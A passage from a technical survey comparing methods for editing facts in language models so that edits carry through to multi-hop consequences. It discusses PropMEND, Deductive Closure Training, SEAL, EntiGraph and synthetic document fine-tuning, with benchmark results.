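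PropMEND's gains also vary by question type. On compositionality I, which consists mostly of bridge questions with non-verbatim answers, it scored 27.7, compared with 24.9 for prompting and 11.0 for the unedited model. On logical generalisation, it scored 25.0, below the 31.9 from prompting.

### Controlled RippleEdit

Small models lack many of the facts needed to answer RippleEdits questions, so Liu and colleagues built Controlled RippleEdit from entities and relations mostly within these models' knowledge.

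Each instance is a short story that links a made-up person or company to three real entities of the same type. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The questions refer to one of those countries without naming it, for example by asking for the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The answer isn't in the story, so the model has to combine the new fact with something it already knows, as in the question about the prime minister's birth year.

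From 760 real entities and 48 relations, the researchers kept 189 entities and 38 relations, removing those on which a small model answered badly. The entities are people, countries, languages, events, organisations, species and creative works. The researchers used 4,000 stories to train the hypernetwork and 500 different stories, with the same entities and relations, to test it. Three more test sets contain entities, relations or both that were not in the hypernetwork's training data. Before editing Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers trained it on 500 question-answer pairs covering the single facts, so that missing knowledge would be less of an obstacle.

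In the table, "familiar" means included in the hypernetwork's training data, and "new" means not included. The language model itself should know all of the entities. The best earlier editor is MEMIT in the first three rows and fine-tuning on the story in the last.

| Test set | No edit | Best earlier editor | PropMEND | Story in the prompt | PropMEND's share of the prompt gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
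| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 102% |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 59.4 | 53% |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 58.6 | 47% |
| Both new | 9.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 51.9 | 20% |

When the entities and relations had both appeared in training, PropMEND matched prompting and scored four times as high as any earlier editor. It achieved about half of prompting's gain when either the entities or the relations were new, and a fifth when both were. Prompting's own score fell much less, from 63.1 to 51.9, so harder questions explain only a small part of PropMEND's decline.

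Liu and colleagues measured locality with direct questions about the real entities, such as the currency of the United States. After PropMEND edits, the score rose from 91.2 to 93.6 on the familiar set and fell by 2.5 to 6.9 points on the other three. Putting the story in the prompt lowered the score by a similar amount, 3.0 to 9.6 points across all four sets. These questions are closely related to the story and don't measure damage to the model's other abilities.

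The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time, using a version of PropMEND that needs less compute and edits five layers just above the middle of the model.

| Version | Familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mid-upper layers | 56.7 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| Paraphrases in the outer loss | 10.6 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| Inner loss on answer tokens only | 42.5 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
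| Top five layers | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 9.9 |

Putting paraphrases back into the outer loss reduced the score on familiar questions from 56.7 to 10.6, which is hardly better than making no edit. Almost all of PropMEND's advantage therefore comes from training on consequences. The choice of layers matters on every test set. Training on all tokens helps with familiar entities and new relations but makes almost no difference when the entities are new.

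In a larger run, Liu and colleagues used 30,000 training stories and gave each matrix its own hypernetwork, which increased the total parameter count from 163 million to 3.4 billion. The score rose to 98.5 on the familiar set, 42.2 on new entities and 42.9 on new relations. When both the entities and relations were new, it went from 17.7 to 17.8. The same change on Llama-3.2-1B raised the score on that set from 18.3 to 20.9.

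### Did it learn to propagate, or learn certain relations?

The hypernetwork was trained on 152 entities and 31 relations. Each relation applies to only one type of entity, which makes 687 possible pairs, such as South Korea and its currency. With four to five questions per story, the 4,000 stories would cover each pair roughly 27 times on average, and the 30,000 stories about 200 times. So although Adam Jacobson, in the familiar test set, is new to the hypernetwork, it has already trained on the link from South Korea to the won.

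A hypernetwork could do well on such a test by memorising a table of consequences. When the gradient comes from a story about South Korea, it could write "won" and "Seoul" into the weights as facts about Jacobson, and the model would then answer without retrieving anything about the country.

The larger run provides some evidence that this happened. The edited model scored 98.5 on two-step questions. When asked directly for the second fact, the unedited model scored 91.2 and the edited model scored 96.0. If the edited model had answered the two-step questions by looking up those same facts, it should not have scored higher on them than on the direct questions, so at least some of its answers probably came from the hypernetwork.

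Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for the results on new entities. The hypernetwork was not trained on Hungary's currency, so a right answer should depend mostly on facts already stored in the language model. The rise in score from 6.8 to 34.7 is the best sign that PropMEND enables the model to use a new fact in a further step, at least for relations included in the hypernetwork's training. Some of the rise might come from the model giving typical answers, though, since many of the languages in the benchmark share a script and many of the species are mammals.

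Each story also contains three entities of the same type. An editor that linked Jacobson to all three countries, without recording which was which, would pick the right one a third of the time. If the model then answered nine in ten direct questions correctly, it would score about 30. PropMEND's scores on new entities and new relations are only a little above that. Counting the wrong answers that fit another entity in the same story would test this explanation. It is plausible because Derehag found many such errors with Doc-to-LoRA.

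The set of new relations is also easier than its name suggests, because one of them, the alphabet or script of a language, is nearly the same as a relation used in training, the writing system of a language. The fairest test of general propagation is therefore the set in which both the entities and the relations are new. On that set, PropMEND gained 8.6 points over no edit, while fine-tuning gained 2.1. The advantage is probably real, since the margin of error on 447 questions is about four points, but using a hypernetwork 20 times larger with more than seven times as much training did not increase it on Qwen.

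PropMEND seems to have learned mostly how to handle particular relations, plus a little that carries over to others. That would be enough for some uses. For example, an operator who updates officeholders could train the hypernetwork on birth years, parties, spouses and home towns. A new prime minister would then fall under the row for new entities, where PropMEND achieves about half of the prompt gain. The Burnham edit would still be harder in one respect than an edit about Jacobson, who is invented, so the model has no old facts about him to overcome.

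### Evidence from 2026

The other 2026 work on learned editors uses hypernetworks that read text directly instead of transforming a gradient. *SHINE* (2026) describes one that, like Doc-to-LoRA, produces a low-rank adapter in a single pass. The paper reports scores close to those of prompting on several sets of multi-hop questions, but, as in Doc-to-LoRA's multi-hop test, the supplied text contains every fact needed to answer them.

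Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested whether an adapter's facts combine with the model's own, using SHINE with Qwen3-8B. They built two-hop questions by pairing a real fact that the model could recall with an invented one that it could not know. They supplied the invented fact either in the prompt or in the adapter, through the hypernetwork, and the model had to answer with only an entity's name. The table shows the percentages of answers that gave the correct entity and that gave the bridge entity, which links the two facts, instead.

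| Where the facts were | Correct answer | Bridge given instead |
|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt, then the model's own fact | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| New fact in the adapter, then the model's own fact | 0.25 | 97.0 |
| Model's own fact, then new fact in the prompt | 80.1 | 5.8 |
| Model's own fact, then new fact in the adapter | 3.1 | 95.0 |

Such a model would answer "Andy Burnham" when asked for the year the prime minister was born. Shi saw the same error, though less often, after fine-tuning. This result shows that a model can score well on questions about a document while propagating almost none of its facts, which is why PropMEND's outer loss matters. Other hypernetworks may not fail this way, since SHINE's training rewards answers drawn from the supplied text.

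Zheng and colleagues then added a parallel chain with the same relations but different entities, and asked about each chain in turn. When the adapter supplied the first fact, the model named the right bridge in 47.6% of cases and the other chain's bridge in 46.1%. The adapter was responding to the relation in the question and hardly at all to the person. With the second fact in the prompt, accuracy fell from 96.4% with one chain to between 1% and 2% with two. An editor can therefore score well on a test with only one candidate answer without connecting the facts. Controlled RippleEdit is less exposed to this problem because each story has three candidates, but all three belong to the same invented person, so it doesn't test whether an editor confuses one person with another.

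Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) are more optimistic about generalisation in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*. They trained hypernetworks of 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters on more than a million questions of one to four hops. For each question, the hypernetwork received one fact from the chain mixed with irrelevant facts, and the language model had to supply the rest of the chain. On subject areas left out of training, such as philosophy and civil engineering, performance improved faster with language model size than it did with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Enlarging the language model also helped substantially more than enlarging the hypernetwork, which may partly explain why PropMEND's larger run gained so little on its hardest test.

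However, they say that they do not study editing. They train on a fixed set of real facts from Wikidata, many of which the language model may already know. The trend with scale is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a hypernetwork can carry an unexpected change, such as a new prime minister, through relations it wasn't trained on.

Shi argues that PropMEND and similar methods supply more or better answers when the real fault is the form in which an edit stores the bridge. LEGIBLE, which corrects that form directly, trains on no multi-hop questions, so it cannot have memorised consequences. On an earlier benchmark by Balesni and colleagues, which also links invented people to real entities, LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 11% after plain fine-tuning to 41%. The model scored 66% when the question named the real entity. These figures are not comparable with PropMEND's, because the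 questions differ and the model is almost five times as large as PropMEND's. Still, they suggest that a method can achieve a good part of the possible gain without training on the relations it will be tested on. However, LEGIBLE has to train on each new edit for 40 passes, whereas PropMEND applies one transformed gradient.

### Limits of the experiments

Liu and colleagues tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The pattern was the same on the largest, Llama-3.2-3B, where PropMEND scored 69.9 on the familiar set and 19.2 when both entities and relations were new, compared with 66.1 and 52.5 for prompting. Whether the pattern holds for models many times larger is unknown. Larger models use their prompts better, so prompting would be harder for PropMEND to match.

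The hypernetwork is also large. The researchers describe it as the same size as the model it edits, though their figures range from about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B in the main run to more than twice its size in the larger one. Training usually took around ten hours, and every new language model would need its own training run. All the questions have short answers, and in a preliminary study the edited models tended to write worse long answers.

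Every PropMEND result comes from a single edit applied to a fresh copy of the model. MEND combines simultaneous edits by adding their weight changes, and its success rate on a small model fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125. Dhankhar and colleagues warn that both MEND and PropMEND become unstable beyond roughly 1,000 facts, but the study they cite dates from 2024, before PropMEND existed. Liu and colleagues suggest including several updates in the inner step during training, so that the hypernetwork would learn to make edits that work together.

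## Fine-tuning on generated implications: Deductive Closure Training

PropMEND's hypernetwork is trained on the consequences of some edits and must generalise to others. A more direct approach is to write out the consequences of each new edit and train the model on those. A model fine-tuned on an edit alone seldom learns what follows from it, but can often infer this when the edit is in its prompt. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, therefore had a model generate the implications of a statement, then fine-tuned it on them. The method is named after the deductive closure of a set of statements, which is everything that follows from them.

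### How the method works

Deductive Closure Training (DCT) starts from seed statements, which can be edits, facts from a trusted source, or claims the model generated itself. It handles each seed as follows.

1. The model reads a prompt with worked examples and writes statements that follow from the seed (implications).
2. With another prompt, it writes statements that conflict with the seed (contradictions).
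3. In an optional check, the model rereads each statement beside the seed and judges whether the seed really implies or contradicts it. The program drops any statement that fails.
4. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true, judging each one separately.
5. The program looks for the most probable way to label all the statements true or false without breaking a logical relation.
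6. It fine-tunes the model on the statements labelled true.

Let rⱼ be a statement, with j = 0 for the seed, and let tⱼ be 1 if its label is true and 0 if it is false. A set of labels T has probability

p(T) = Π p(tⱼ | rⱼ).

The consistency score c(T) is 0 if the seed is true while one of its implications is false or one of its contradictions is true. Otherwise it is 1. The program chooses

T* = argmax c(T) p(T),

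and fine-tuning then maximises Σ tⱼ log p(rⱼ).

In an invented example, a model trained on older text gives the seed "Burnham is prime minister" a probability of 0.2, the implication "The prime minister was born in 1970" 0.3 and the contradiction "Starmer is prime minister" 0.9. Each statement can be labelled true or false, so there are eight possible sets of labels.

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Probability | Consistency |
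|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.054 | 0 |
| True | True | False | 0.006 | 1 |
| True | False | True | 0.126 | 0 |
| True | False | False | 0.014 | 0 |
| False | True | True | 0.216 | 1 |
| False | True | False | 0.024 | 1 |
| False | False | True | 0.504 | 1 |
| False | False | False | 0.056 | 1 |

The most probable consistent set labels the seed false and the contradiction true, so the program would train the model on the claim that Starmer is prime minister. This will happen with almost any real edit. Labeling a seed false places no restriction on the other labels, so a seed to which the model assigns a probability below 50% is always labeled false, however plausible its implications are.

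For an edit, the operator therefore fixes the seed's label as true. Only the second row is then consistent, so the probabilities no longer matter. The program trains on the seed and its implications, but not on the contradictions. The evaluation now only discards generated statements that don't fit the edit.

The full search is useful when nobody supplies trusted seeds. On CREAK, a test of whether claims about people and things are true, Llama-2-7B labelled 71.7% correctly with an ordinary prompt. After DCT on claims it had generated itself, it scored 83.5%, or 77.5% without the consistency step. Akyürek and colleagues also prove that such training helps if reading a correct related answer improves the model's next answer by enough to make up for the model's mistakes in the related answers. For example, if the model answers its seed questions correctly 80% of the time, seeing a correct seed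 answer in the prompt has to raise its chance of a right answer by at least a quarter.

### Writing the second hop into the training data

A model asked only for implications often rewords the edit. For MQuAKE, Akyürek and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to produce what they call correlative implications. The model first recalls five facts related to the edit, then combines them with the edit. In the prompt's worked example, the edit is the claim that Stephen Hawking grew up in Russia. One related fact is that Moscow is the capital of Russia, which together with the edit implies that Moscow is the capital of Hawking's home country.

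The Burnham edit would produce text like this:

- **Edit:** The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham.
- **Related fact:** Andy Burnham was born in 1970.
- **Implication:** The prime minister of the United Kingdom was born in 1970.
- **Training question:** In what year was the prime minister of the United Kingdom born?

The training question is almost identical to the test question, and the implication serves as its answer. When the model writes the implication, both facts are in its context, so it doesn't need a silent second lookup. In effect, DCT does the step-by-step reasoning once, before training, so that afterward the model only has to recall one sentence when asked.

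But the method generates only one layer of implications, while MQuAKE's chains contain up to four facts. The model also treats each edit separately and recalls the related facts with its old weights. In the WALL-E example, a model given only the edit about the film's creator might write that the creator's employer is in Glasgow, although the other edit moves that employer to Beijing.

### The comparison on MQuAKE

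Akyürek and colleagues made between 10 and 1,000 counterfactual edits to Llama-2-7B at a time. For DCT, they turned every generated statement into a question and answer and trained a low-rank adapter, by default for 30 passes over the data. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions answered correctly, with standard errors over three runs, except for the 1,000-edit setting, which they ran only once.

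| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 15.3 ± 4.4 | 18.3 ± 3.5 | 12.0 ± 1.0 | 12.1 ± 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.7 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 5.4 | 5.5 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4 ± 2.9 | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 3.1 ± 1.2 | 3.6 ± 1.2 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 ± 2.9 | 11.7 ± 5.1 | 6.0 ± 0.7 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 0.6 |
| DCT, plain implications | 20.0 ± 6.7 | 20.5 ± 6.1 | 14.0 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 1.9 | 8.1 |
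| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7 ± 5.0 | 29.4 ± 6.8 | 25.6 ± 3.8 | 14.2 ± 1.2 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both | 30.0 ± 6.7 | 35.6 ± 4.8 | 15.6 ± 7.3 | 18.9 ± 2.1 | 15.4 |

With 10 edits, correlative implications scored 26 points above MeLLo, a gap too large for the errors to explain. But a run with 10 edits has only about 30 test questions, three per edit. The figures don't show whether correlative implications work better alone or combined with plain ones, because which one scores higher changes from column to column.

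DCT's advantage mostly disappears as the number of edits grows. Accuracy with correlative implications fell from 41.7% to 12.3%, and at 1,000 edits the combined set was only four points ahead of MeLLo. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much that lead would vary.

The baselines were also fairly weak. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo had reached 31.8% on 1,000 edited instances in Zhong and colleagues' tests. MEMIT's collapse is surprising because, on GPT-J with chain of thought, it had fallen only from 11.8% with one edited instance to 7.9% with 1,000. The different model and prompt may explain the difference, but MEMIT's settings may also have been poorly suited to Llama-2.

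The row for continuations shows plain fine-tuning on continuations that the model wrote with the edit in its prompt, according to the appendix, although Akyürek and colleagues introduce this baseline as the 2023 context distillation method. They report that this fine-tuning did better than distillation on MQuAKE but give no score for distillation, so the table doesn't show how far DCT is ahead of distillation.

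The comparison also does not measure locality, so a model that had learned to output "Burnham" or "1970" too readily would not score lower. The experiments used MQuAKE before it was corrected, so some of the expected answers were probably wrong, especially with 1,000 edits.

### The reversal curse

The Burnham edit also changes the answer to "What office does Andy Burnham hold?", which asks for the same fact in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that fine-tuning almost never carries a fact over to the reversed question. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

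The model failed just as completely when the training sentences began with the name. When asked who fitted a description, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, and neither did including other facts stated in both orders. But a model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so reversal is a natural test for DCT.

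Akyürek and colleagues used their general prompt for implications, which doesn't include an instruction to write reversals. The middle three columns show the percentage of reversed questions answered correctly. The last column shows how often the model generated a reversed statement without that instruction.

| Training statement | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on continuations | DCT | Statements reversed |
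|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 2.2 | 7.1 | 48.3 | 22 |
| Person, then description | 3.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 | 6 |
| Description, then person | 3.0 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 43 |

DCT made a large difference only for parents and children. In the second row, fine-tuning on continuations did better than DCT but lowered accuracy in the trained direction to 54.3%, compared with 81.3% for DCT. The model rarely reversed statements in that row, which helps explain DCT's small gain. In the third row, it reversed 43% of the statements but answered only 15.7% of the questions. Those questions required it to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than giving a name.

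If a model can learn a fact only in the directions it has practised, it won't learn any implication it fails to write. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found strong evidence that models are limited in this way. They trained models to restore hidden words in a sentence, which makes them predict the beginning from the end as well as the end from the beginning. On the invented celebrities, two versions of this training answered 86.4% and 45.0% of the reversed questions. When they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. The internal states for the two directions also stayed far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts.

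Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on facts in one direction, together with apparently empty statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The model then answered up to 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without those statements. The training data contained no reversed facts, so writing out every reversal may not be necessary.

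A better prompt and a stronger model can also close much of the gap. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrity data plus model-written inferences from it, generated with a prompt that included examples of reversals. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to almost 100%, although the model only had to rank the right name above three wrong ones.

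Written inferences also improved answers to syllogisms about nonsense words, which the model couldn't have known from pretraining. Questions about a category remained difficult when the training data stated only which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else from what it knew about the larger category.

### When the generated text is wrong

DCT also trains on the model's mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues checked a sample of the statements generated for MQuAKE by hand and found that only 36% of the correlative implications strictly followed from the edit, though they judged 69% plausible. After an edit that changed the basketball player Chauncey Billups's sport to pesäpallo, which is popular in Finland, the model wrote that he was born in Finland.

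Such guesses do little harm in a benchmark of false edits, but training on them in a real update would add new errors to the weights. For example, a model whose weights encode Burnham's earlier post might generate the claim that the UK prime minister is also Mayor of Greater Manchester.

The optional check on generated statements filters out mistakes, but it also removes many valid implications the model could have learned from. In a sample of 100 statements generated for CREAK, 74 were valid. The check kept 33, of which 27 were valid, so it removed 20 invalid statements and 47 valid ones.

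*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the guesswork by taking rules from Wikidata, such as that a person's mother is usually the father's spouse. If an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse and adds a second edit making that person Alice's mother. The model can still name the wrong spouse, but the rule determines what kind of statement follows. Rules can't settle every case. If an edit gives Alice a new sibling, either sibling's father could be changed to match the other's.

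The table shows results, in percentages, on RippleEdits for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one edit at a time. The scores for compositional questions combine the benchmark's two kinds of compositional question.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositional questions | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 | 34.3 | 38.0 |
| MEMIT with derived facts | 58.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 23.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 |
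| LoRA fine-tuning with derived facts | 65.7 | 51.0 | 48.2 |

Locality didn't decline here, but it did when Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 edits at once. Including derived facts lowered the model's score on preservation, the test of whether an edit leaves other valid answers in place, from 24.4% to 11.6%. A version of MEMIT showed almost no such loss, so the decline depends on how the editing method writes the extra facts into the model. The DCT experiments could have missed this kind of loss.

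### Near-copies of the test questions

The gains in that table are largest on logical generalisation, the test the rules were meant to cover. Dong and colleagues mined rules specifically for the relations in RippleEdits. A high score may therefore show only that the editor was trained on questions like those in the test, and be weak evidence of how it handles questions that nobody anticipated.

DCT's prompts for MQuAKE raise the same concern, because they steer the model towards the kinds of consequence that the benchmark tests. Four of the five related facts in the Hawking example concern a country's language, leader, continent and capital, all relations in the benchmark. The prompt that turns statements into questions includes "What is the capital of the country where Priyanka Chopra is from?", and one of MQuAKE's own questions asks for the capital of the country where Gordon Moore holds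 citizenship. However, the prompts don't contain the test answers, and the model still has to produce the right facts for each edit.

The best way to find out how much this matters is to remove the tested consequences from the training text. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) did so with a related method, which first makes an edit with MEMIT, then uses a knowledge graph to find facts about the new object and adds them in a second round of edits. After making Rishi Sunak prime minister, for example, it edits the model to complete "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". The table shows the percentage of MQuAKE questions answered correctly without chain of thought, with one question's edits applied at a time.

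| Model | MEMIT | K-Edit without the tested links | K-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 8.1 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 5.9 | 8.2 | 11.1 |

About half of the improvement remained when the second round left out the links needed for the test questions, so training on some consequences of an edit seems to make others easier to infer. This benefit was much smaller for two-hop questions, the kind K-Edit trains on. With chain of thought, K-Edit gained 7.9 points over MEMIT on these questions, but 6.0 of those points depended on writing the tested link into the model.

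K-Edit also kept almost the same locality as MEMIT, with specificity of 79.5% compared with 80.6% after 1,000 edits to GPT-J. However, Markowitz and colleagues took their second-hop facts from Wikidata, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a model's own, less reliable implications. The scores are also low. GPT-J answered about one question in seven correctly, even with the tested links included.

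If the model learns mainly what appears in its training text, an obvious response is to generate more of it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) includes prompts for a "very long list of implications" of a passage, and others for rewritten passages or question-answer pairs. Longer lists should miss fewer consequences, but they will contain more wrong ones unless the model also becomes more accurate.

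## Larger and more varied generated training data

Asking for a longer list of implications helps, but the longest list is not always the best. *Self-Adapting Language Models* compares five prompts that ask Qwen2.5-7B to write training text about a SQuAD passage. For each prompt, the model trained on the passage and the text it had written, then answered questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, less than one percentage point above no training.

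| Text the model wrote | Correct answers | After two rounds of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

The last column shows the effect of SEAL, which trains the model to write better training text for itself. One round works as follows.

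1. The model reads 50 passages and writes five candidate texts about each.
2. For each candidate, the program trains a low-rank adapter and scores the adapted model on questions about the passage. It does this three times with different random seeds and averages the scores.
3. It keeps the best candidate for each passage.
4. It fine-tunes the model to write texts like those 50 winners.

A round therefore takes 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs. With the ordinary implications prompt, after two rounds the model's text worked about as well as text from GPT-4.1, which gave 46.3%. When the model learned 200 passages in a single run, SEAL's text gave 43.8% and GPT-4.1's gave 39.4%.

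The model may have learned, in part, simply to write more. In one example its texts grew much longer over the rounds, and asking the original model for a long list worked better than SEAL with the ordinary prompt. The questions are about details in the passage, so the scores measure recall. A rewritten passage keeps those details, which probably explains why rewriting scored highest.

### News items and what follows from them

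A test that includes consequences produced a different ranking. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) contains 75 hypothetical but plausible news items, 15 each about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions per item. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another item announces a new option in a programming library, and a question asks what a line of code will print.

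Some questions are much easier. In one item, the new fact is that Andres Patel has become the fastest man over 100 metres, and the question is who the fastest man is. The overall score therefore measures recall as well as propagation.

Park and colleagues tested six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest struggled even with the news in the prompt. From 3 billion parameters upwards, the models did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. To close this gap, each model wrote one of three kinds of training text:

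- **Paraphrases:** the model reworded the item ten times in one conversation, with instructions to vary the style.
- **Implications:** it wrote paragraphs about what the news implies, turning to a different aspect each time.
- **Self-QA:** it wrote questions about the news in one conversation. In another, it answered them with the news in its prompt, writing out its reasoning without mentioning the news item.

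With 1,024 training conversations per item, Self-QA did best across model sizes. In mathematics and coding, the larger models scored nearly as well as they did with the news in the prompt. The gap was wider in the other three subjects. Implications also helped the 14-billion-parameter model, but paraphrases did not.

Park and colleagues also trained every model on Self-QA text from every other model. Training succeeded only when both the model that generated the text and the model trained on it were capable enough. A strong model could still learn more from a weaker model's text than the weaker model itself did.

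The models in this test could reason in writing before choosing an answer, so they didn't have to make a second lookup without writing anything down. For each run, the researchers reported whichever of eleven checkpoints did best on the test questions, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. By the end of training, models fine-tuned on the news alone had almost always fallen to zero accuracy, so Self-QA's real advantage may be larger than reported.

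The question-and-answer format ranked first here but last in the SEAL comparison before reinforcement learning. The different test questions may explain this, as may the content of the answers. Self-QA answers include reasoning, while the SEAL prompt is only to rewrite the passage in question-and-answer form. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that training on answers without explanations led to poor accuracy.

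### Why the news should not come first

When Park and colleagues began each training conversation with the news itself, the models learned almost nothing, regardless of their size or the kind of text that followed. The researchers call this contextual shadowing.

This happens because training changes a model only where it predicts badly. Suppose a training answer says that the prime minister was born in 1970. Without the news, the model might give "1970" a probability of 0.05, so fine-tuning pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.95. If the conversation has already stated that Burnham is prime minister, the probability might be 0.90 and the push only 0.10. Because the model can get the answer right by using the conversation, training does little to make it store the answer. The opening statement of the news still produces a large loss, so the training resembles fine-tuning on the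 news alone.

The same problem could affect any document that states a fact early and applies it later, as textbooks and news reports do. Context distillation avoids it by leaving the fact out of the student model's input. Generated implications avoid it if each one is a separate training example.

### Growth with the amount of text

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) took generation much further in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with EntiGraph, a method that turns a small collection of documents into a large one in two steps.

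1. A language model lists the important people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
2. For every pair and every group of three, it writes a text about how those entities are related in the document.

The variety comes from combining entities. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it yields 1,330 different writing tasks.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text and asked it 4,609 four-choice questions about the source texts. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Without this training, the model scored 60.4% when given passages retrieved from the source texts, so training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval. Training on the source texts alone made the model slightly worse, and training on repeated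 rewordings of them produced much smaller gains.

With EntiGraph, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the 16.7-point gain is spread evenly over the eight and a half doublings between 1.3 million and 455 million tokens, each doubling added about two points, and the last one required over 200 million additional tokens.

Yang and colleagues explain the curve with a simplified model that memorises every relation it reads and infers nothing. Each generated text picks two entities, looks for a chain of stated relations between them and writes down where the chain leads. Expected accuracy after t texts is then approximately

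p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ), summed over k.

Here p is the share of relations that the source states, and C is the share that generation can eventually add. The sum runs over groups of these missing relations. Group k contains a fraction μ(k) of them, and each text has a probability aₖ of adding any given relation in the group. Common relations appear early and rare ones late, so growth is fast at first, then logarithmic, and finally stops. The formula fits the measured curve closely, although a sum of many exponentials can fit many curves.

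A single fact edit gives EntiGraph very little source material. For example, "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham" contains only one pair of main entities. Someone would first have to supply a longer document or have a model recall related facts, as in Deductive Closure Training.

Han and colleagues used the same questions to test how far such methods scale. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of EntiGraph text, rephrased documents, documents rewritten with strategies the generator devised, or question-answer pairs. With each type alone, accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval. With equal parts question-answer pairs and rewritten documents, accuracy kept rising and reached 67.0%, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval. Mixing different kinds of document added almost nothing. Telling the generator to focus each document on a particular question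 increased the relative gain over retrieval to 4.4%.

Larger models needed less generated text. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model would match retrieval with 102 times as many generated tokens as the source contains, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 813 times as many. Both figures are extrapolations, since these runs stopped at about 50 times the source.

### Consequences several steps away

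The questions in these experiments are mostly about the source documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for effects much further from the edited fact. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true. A language model proposes types of document, such as news reports and textbooks, then ideas for each type, and then writes the documents and revises them once.

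The description can specify consequences that the edit alone leaves open. For example, if an edit changed gravity to an inverse cube law, the description could include whether a year would still be the same length.

Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 documents per claim and as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested its consequences in three ways:

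- **Downstream tasks:** writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications:** describing temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimates:** making a rough calculation of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long hotter ovens last.

The model usually followed the new claim on all three tests, though less so in downstream tasks when the claim was blatantly false. Prompting with the best of 20 prompts that Claude had written also worked well. AlphaEdit did poorly, even though Slocum and colleagues split the description into many single-sentence edits for it. On these tests, training on millions of tokens worked about as well as a good prompt, and the trained model didn't need the prompt.

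This is some of the best evidence that a change to the weights can affect distant conclusions. However, the scoring was fairly lenient, since another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and ambiguous answers didn't count. Some of the tested consequences could also have been in the training text, because the description included possible implications, and 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F may well mention bakery safety or worn-out ovens.

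Slocum and colleagues also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts generated them. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the description. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved how well the model handled the new facts' consequences.

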